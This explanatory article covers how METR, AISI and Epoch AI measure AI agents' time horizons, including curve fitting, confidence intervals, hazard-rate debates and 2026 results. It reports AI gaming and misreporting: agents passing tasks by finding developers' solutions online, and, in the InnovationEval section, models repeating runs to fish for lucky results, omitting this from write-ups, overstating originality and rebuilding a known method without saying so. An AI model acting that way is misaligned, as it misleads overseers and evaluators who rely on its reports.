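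**Token limits.** A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and researchers usually cap how many an agent can use. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the cap from 64,000 tokens to five million on Humanity's Last Exam increased success rates by about 12 points on average. Success rates rose by only 0.3 points when they almost doubled an already generous cap on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. A much higher cap also added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which uses doctors' rubrics to grade answers to medical questions.

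Token limits affect time horizons more than they affect a typical benchmark score, because long tasks run out of tokens first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. Raising the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the growth trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI has tested the link between tokens and human time only in software and cybersecurity. HealthBench suggests that extra tokens may help less in fields where an agent can't check its own work.

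Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 7 of 72 runs on SpatialBench-Long with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and in 4 of 72 with the Pi scaffold. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is as large as many of the differences between models on the same benchmark. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fixes spurious failures before the main measurement.

On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of tasks with a numeric answer and 24.0% of those that required an exact sequence or chemical structure. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says that small differences in calculation or formatting may explain some of these failures. Some strictness is justified, because one wrong letter can make a DNA sequence useless. A correct number in the wrong format is much less serious, since a person could fix it in seconds.

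Agents sometimes pass a task while doing little or none of the intended work, which researchers call **reward hacking**. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison of tests and human review because the agent had found the developers' own solution online. For its time horizon measurements, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

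In biology tasks, an AI may recall or guess a conclusion instead of working it out from the data. Diks and colleagues remove details that would identify the original study, and base some tasks on unpublished results. *scBench-Long* includes wrong answers that an agent would probably choose if it relied on textbook knowledge about cell types instead of the data. These precautions make guessing less likely to succeed, but a scorer that sees only the final answer cannot tell a lucky guess from a sound analysis.

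## Turning success rates into a time horizon

METR plots each task by the time it takes a human and the agent's success rate, then fits a curve to the points using logistic regression. This method estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with another quantity.

### The calculation

1. The agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR's page of current measurements gives six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a scorer awards partial marks, METR converts them using a threshold based on human performance.

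2. METR takes the logarithm of each task's human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from eight hours to 16. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, so on an ordinary scale most of them would sit in a clump near zero.

3. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble others in the suite. It sorts the tasks into about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks, and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

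4. For each AI model separately, a program finds the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

5. The human time at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task with human time t, h is the horizon and b is the steepness. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, and so is any power of it, which makes p one half. If b is large, the agent almost always succeeds at tasks shorter than h and almost always fails at longer ones. If b is small, success declines gradually over a wide range of lengths. The term (t/h)^b is the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding.

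Suppose that b is 0.8 for the invented bookkeeping agent, which has a horizon of four hours. For a one-hour task, t/h is 0.25, and 0.25^0.8 is 0.33, so the chance of success is 1/1.33, or about 75%. For a 16-hour task, t/h is 4, and 4^0.8 is 3.03, so the chance of success is 1/4.03, or about 25%. Making a task four times as long roughly triples the odds of failure.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. At 80% success, the odds of failure are one to four, so (t/h)^b must equal 1/4. Solving for t gives h × (1/4)^(1/b). For the bookkeeping agent, that is 4 hours × 0.177, or about 42 minutes.

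As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use the models' release dates. The exponential growth in time horizons is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

METR calculates the 80% horizon from h and b, rather than finding the task length at which the agent actually succeeded 80% of the time. Both h and b depend on the agent's results at every length. According to METR's January note on limitations, better performance on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

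Suppose an update makes the bookkeeping agent better at 16-hour jobs and changes nothing else. The curve has to flatten to pass through the higher points on the right, and the best fit might now have a horizon of five hours and a b of 0.6. Predicted success on 16-hour jobs rises from 25% to 33%, but the 80% horizon falls from 42 minutes to 30, even though the agent is no worse at short jobs.

This makes it hard to interpret results like the one in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The article concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 is mainly better at long tasks. That may be right, but a curve with only two adjustable numbers would tend to produce this pattern for any model that improved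 mostly on long tasks, even if it also improved a little on short ones.

A more flexible curve could fit the top and bottom of the range separately. In its note, METR recommends one for large enough benchmarks, but says its own has too few tasks to support many more parameters. The 80% horizon also began as a check on whether the choice of 50% affected the trend. It serves that purpose well, since Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

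There is a case for giving all models the same steepness. In a review of its modelling choices published in March, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well different curves predicted results on the omitted family. Curves with a shared b predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian, using their own tests, found that a shared b did better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. If all models share one value of b, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both adds nothing to the comparison between models.

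### What the confidence interval covers

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that the "true" figure might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on random samples of the data. To build each sample, a program draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It can draw the same item more than once, so each sample contains some duplicates and lacks some of the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a new curve to each of 10,000 samples, and the interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

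The interval mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It is much wider than the variation to expect if METR ran the same tasks again. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it measured five models on the same tasks with both the old and new systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old system and 270 on the new one, although both intervals ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. GPT-4o had the largest proportional change, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

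Changing the tasks had larger effects. With the expanded suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so high because the suite had few tasks that the model reliably failed. To find where a curve crosses 50%, researchers need tasks on both sides of the crossing. If a resampled suite leaves out several of the hardest tasks, few failures remain to lower the curve at longer task lengths, and it may not reach 50% until 20 hours. The Decoder reports that METR thinks the upper limit is probably noise from limited data.

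This problem gets worse as a benchmark saturates, because better models fail fewer of its tasks. Adding longer tasks helps for a while. After METR did so in January, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper limit fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned on its page of current measurements that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

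Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual intervals suggest. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, they raise every model's horizon, so much of the error cancels when researchers compare models or calculate a doubling time. Even so, METR says in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

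### METR's review of its modelling choices

The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. In its March review, METR tested how much that assumption matters, after finding a mistake in its own calculation.

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to discourage extreme values. METR's penalty pulled b towards zero, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through them falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so strong models' horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short, because most of their results are on tasks longer than their horizons. When METR corrected the mistake on March 3, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

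The method itself has a similar problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The fitting procedure heavily penalizes failures where the curve predicted near-certain success. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent manages 90%, flattening the whole curve can improve the fit a lot. A few failures on one-minute tasks can therefore lengthen a horizon measured in hours.

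METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. It altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Others used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, or averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

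The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. The model succeeded in every run on three of these, including one that its predecessor never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks that Claude Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task. If so, the horizon measured with the public tasks included is not an error, though five tasks out of 228 can still add almost five hours to a horizon.

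METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how far these choices can move a single figure:

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes treated as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

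METR concludes that most reasonable alternatives stay within the published intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. This supports the intervals more than the headline figures, because most of the changes METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting people's failed attempts would raise them again. Claude Opus 4.6 was an extreme case because it was closest to the end of the task suite, where the data constrain the curve least. Other models were generally less sensitive to the changes.

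### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

METR's formula treats all two-hour tasks as equally hard for an AI, but some are harder than others. In the reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty at the same time. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

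An 80% horizon can then be *typical* or *marginal*. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would complete 80% of all tasks, including unusually hard and easy ones.

At an 80% success rate, the marginal horizon is shorter because harder tasks lower the average more than easier tasks raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task of average difficulty. It might have a 97% chance on an easier task and a 31% chance on one that is harder by the same amount, which average to 64%. The easier task can add at most 20 percentage points, while the harder one can subtract up to 80. At 50% the gains and losses balance, so the two definitions give the same horizon.

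Moss found that the two 80% horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was less than a minute. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. The best models in the analysis had marginal 80% horizons of about six minutes. Moss argued that the marginal figure is what matters in practice, because someone who hands a task to an AI usually doesn't know whether it is easy or hard for its length. On this view, METR was overstating the length of tasks that models could do with 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

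METR's researchers agreed about which definition matters but disputed the conclusion. In the comments on the post, Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including hard ones, so differences in difficulty already make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure was a typical horizon, but also doubted that it was a marginal one.

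Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading models, Barry's 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. If a researcher guesses two hours for a task that takes eight, the task will look surprisingly hard for its length. Moss's model treats such errors as differences in difficulty, whereas Barry's uses only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

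The factor of ten is a good measure of how much the definition matters within Moss's model, but not of how wrong METR's figures are. Two competent analyses of the same quantity gave estimates several times apart, one above METR's number and one below. Moss thought that estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on analysts' starting assumptions. The definition has less effect on forecasts. Moss found that it changes the dates at which models reach a given horizon by only a year or two, because it shifts all the horizons by a similar factor.

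Some users need an agent to succeed every time, which is stricter than a 50% chance on one run. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average across models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. The bookkeeping agent's four-hour horizon would fall to about 1 hour 40 minutes.

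That drop is smaller than it would be if the four runs were independent, because runs on the same task tend to turn out the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, while METR's formula would predict about 60%. If the runs were independent, the agent would need an 84% chance of success on each to have a 50% chance of four successes, and the bookkeeping agent's curve reaches 84% only for tasks of about half an hour.

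### The half-life reading

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed as a simple explanation that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Success would then decay exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of four hours would complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

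This pattern could arise if a task consists of many small steps, any of which can ruin the whole attempt. That would also explain why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Ord's formula has one adjustable number, while METR's has two, and by eye it seemed to fit the data about as well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

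People did not fit the pattern. METR's participants had a 90-minute horizon, so a constant risk of failure would imply a success rate of around 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, but also noted that the participants differed in ability. The strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks, which would flatten the combined curve even if each person had a constant risk. In a footnote, Ord added that the AI results might have the same problem, because some tasks could be riskier per minute than others.

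In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the risk of failure changes over time. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

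Ord also pointed out that the choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data don't show which is right, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

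### Why one curve cannot show how risk changes

In November, Zhao proved that a time-horizon curve cannot show that risk falls during a task. As Ord explains in a footnote, the curve combines different tasks, so it can flatten either because the risk falls within each task or because some tasks are riskier than others.

As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks are risky, with a half-life of 90 minutes, and the other half are safer, with one of 16 hours. Within each task, the risk stays constant. The last row of the table gives the average success rate across both kinds, for comparison with the bookkeeping agent's logistic curve and a single half-life of four hours.

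| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve (h = 4 hours, b = 0.8) | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Constant risk, all tasks alike | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Constant risk, two kinds of task | 94% | 79% | 50% | 25% |

At 16 hours, the agent fails nearly all of the risky tasks, so almost all of its successes are on the safer ones. Someone who saw only the averages might think the agent had become more dependable as it went along. With just two kinds of task, the averages already fit the logistic curve closely.

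Zhao shows that with enough kinds of task the match can be exact. When b is 1 or less, the successive derivatives of the logistic curve alternate in sign. By Bernstein's theorem, any such curve that starts at 100% is a weighted average of curves with constant risk. Zhao also covers rising and falling risks, assuming that every task follows the same pattern of risk, scaled by its difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at all lengths. Under these assumptions, a logistic curve with steepness b can come from any pattern whose k is at least b. The bookkeeping agent's b of 0.8 is therefore compatible with falling risk (a k between 0.8 and 1), constant risk or rising risk.

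The same holds for the Weibull fits that persuaded Ord. A fitted value of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risk but varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave 0.53, lower than the values Ord reported for most AI models. This removes Ord's reason for thinking that risk declines, but it doesn't show that Ord's original proposal was correct. A single half-life for all tasks still fits poorly, though each task could have its own half-life.

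Repeated runs of a task provide some of the missing information because the task's difficulty is the same each time. If risk is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The horizon for two successes in a row should be half the ordinary one, and for four in a row, a quarter. If risk rises during a task, several short runs are safer than one long run, so the horizon should shrink by less. Merlet Echavarría's factor of 2.3 to 2.4 is well below four, which suggests that risk rises during a task.

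Zhao's own analysis of METR's data also found no clear sign of falling risk. In the original suite, the results for all five leading models implied rising risk, and in the larger suite, the results for nine out of ten did. But this evidence is fragile, because none of the ten models' results implied rising risk when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

It also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step depends on the one before. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a model from another developer.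 Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

These were arithmetic exercises, not agent tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect is in METR's suite. But if longer tasks are harder from the start, success will fall steeply with length even if the risk of failure never rises during a task. A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished can't normally separate initial difficulty from rising risk. Zhao recommends also recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint, and building some tasks in a short and a long version that begin with the same steps.

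## Results in software and AI research up to November 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling every year. According to METR's page of current measurements, exponential growth fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR sees little point in fitting a curve that levels off, because there is no slowdown in the data, and without one, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

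### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised another 53 tasks. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scorers, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR then remeasured 14 models and recalculated the doubling time three times, each for models released since a different date.

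| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 match partly because METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both calculations use the old horizons for those models. For later models, the new tasks made growth look faster because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models by 7% to 55%.

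Shortening the doubling time from 109 days to 89 raises growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The models had not changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old confidence interval, but this is limited reassurance because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

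Growth has sped up on both suites, however. In each column of the table, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates. Some of this speedup could come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025.

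It can't explain the later growth, which was all beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of an hour on the new suite, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours. The horizon doubled roughly every four months over that period.

The research group Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately worked on. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

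### The best models reach the end of the suite

In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

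| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
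| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

All of these horizons come from the enlarged suite. The first five date from January, before the correction that shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and researchers have more often estimated how long the very long ones take people instead of timing them. METR had timed people on six of the 14 longest tasks in the old suite, but on only five of the 31 longest in the new one.

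In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. It did not publish horizons for several other models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity and cautions against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### AISI's measurement in cybersecurity

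*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the time-horizon method to a set of self-contained cybersecurity problems. Experts' times come from recorded attempts for just over a third of the tasks and from estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in its suite. Few published time horizons come with all of these conditions, and omitting one can change the meaning a lot, as AISI's test of a higher token limit showed.

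AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But a fixed limit holds newer models back more than older ones, so AISI's measured trend probably understates how fast models are improving when they are given a much higher limit.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both far above the trend. It could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

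The suite's tasks are too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 well. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, the data barely constrain how long their time horizons could be.

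AISI also used METR's published results to calculate a doubling time for software tasks at an 80% success rate since late 2024. The result was 4.2 months, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months. This agreement is useful evidence because the two organisations wrote their own tasks and timed their own experts. But they tested many of the same models on related skills, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

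A horizon is also specific to one version of a model. After first reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version under the same name that did better in its cybersecurity tests.

### METR's November suite

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, reports results from a new task suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

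If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. The result also fits the new doubling rate reasonably well. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes about 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at that rate, and METR had published its first horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven months earlier.

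A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference does not show a slowdown. METR's January update showed that new tasks alone can change the doubling time by 20 days. Press reports have said that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to METR's January estimate for models released since 2023.

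METR did not time people on most of the new tasks. According to Faisal, the report acknowledges that the human times are mostly estimates. METR found such estimates accurate to within a factor of four, but this may not hold for tasks this long.

A consistent error in estimates of task length would matter more than a random one. If METR's researchers tend to estimate that week-long tasks take twice as long as they do, the best models' horizon is closer to 20 hours than 40.

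Such an error would also affect the trend if the times for shorter tasks were right. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon doubles 6.7 times in two years. If the longest tasks were really half as long, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time over those two years would be 4.2 months, which is still very fast growth. The finding that horizons double several times a year can therefore still hold despite a large error in the long tasks, but such an error would invalidate the claim that a model can do a week's work. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the earlier data, published nine days later, also found that the doubling times were much more reliable than the horizons.

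### Tasks that need judgement

The second half of the METR report's title is "and are getting harder to measure". One reason is that tasks are getting longer. Another is that METR also wanted to know whether AI can do the parts of AI research that no program can score, such as choosing a promising direction. Models that write excellent code might still do this poorly.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR, whose researchers scored them as possible additions to their own work. Newsroom America and Faisal both report that the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

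Both articles also report that newer models are better at designing evaluations. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no evaluation was useful, but the bar may be lower than METR's standard for running an evaluation. Neither article defines the bar, so the safest conclusion is that models have improved a lot in a year and that METR did not get an evaluation it wanted to use.

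These results cannot be turned into a time horizon because METR has only a few such tasks, and verdicts like "clearly below" and "borderline above" indicate a direction but not a rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, told MIT Technology Review that judgement-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised how researchers evaluate AI, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

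In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, automatically checked tasks in METR's original suite. The writer and investor Ramez Naam then used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

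This gap does not necessarily mean that the models are 30 or 40 times worse at real work. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. If the companies' figures reflect how long a task takes their own staff, that difference alone could account for much of the gap. Employees probably also apply a stricter standard than an automatic test. But the shorter figure is the one that matters to someone at those companies deciding what to delegate, since the alternative to using the AI is giving the work to a colleague who knows the project.

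### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried a more direct test of research ability, called InnovationEval, which asked AI agents to match a result from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

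GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running the experiments, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only improvements within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

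Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs so that one run would score well by luck. Claude Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. A scorer who read only the write-ups would have given both models too much credit, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check all the work themselves.

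Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Claude Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Models that had the idea struggled to make it work, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

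InnovationEval has compared AI with only one paper so far, and that paper reports a success. Most ideas that human researchers try fail, and a human team with the same instructions and 3,000 hours of computing might also have fallen short of SDPO. The test shows that these agents could not reliably produce a publishable advance on demand. Epoch AI would need to give people the same task and budget to find out how the agents compare with typical researchers.

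In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. As in Epoch AI's test, however, the agents ran experiments but did not produce research that experts would accept.

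### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the AI's work by the standards they apply to a colleague's. These tasks require a model to gather context, which METR's self-contained tasks mostly don't.

This October trial followed an attempt by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho to automate his own job. The AI failed every task, and Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

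That 65% is an average rubric score, not a task pass rate. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two highest-ranked on Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

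## Results in computational biology

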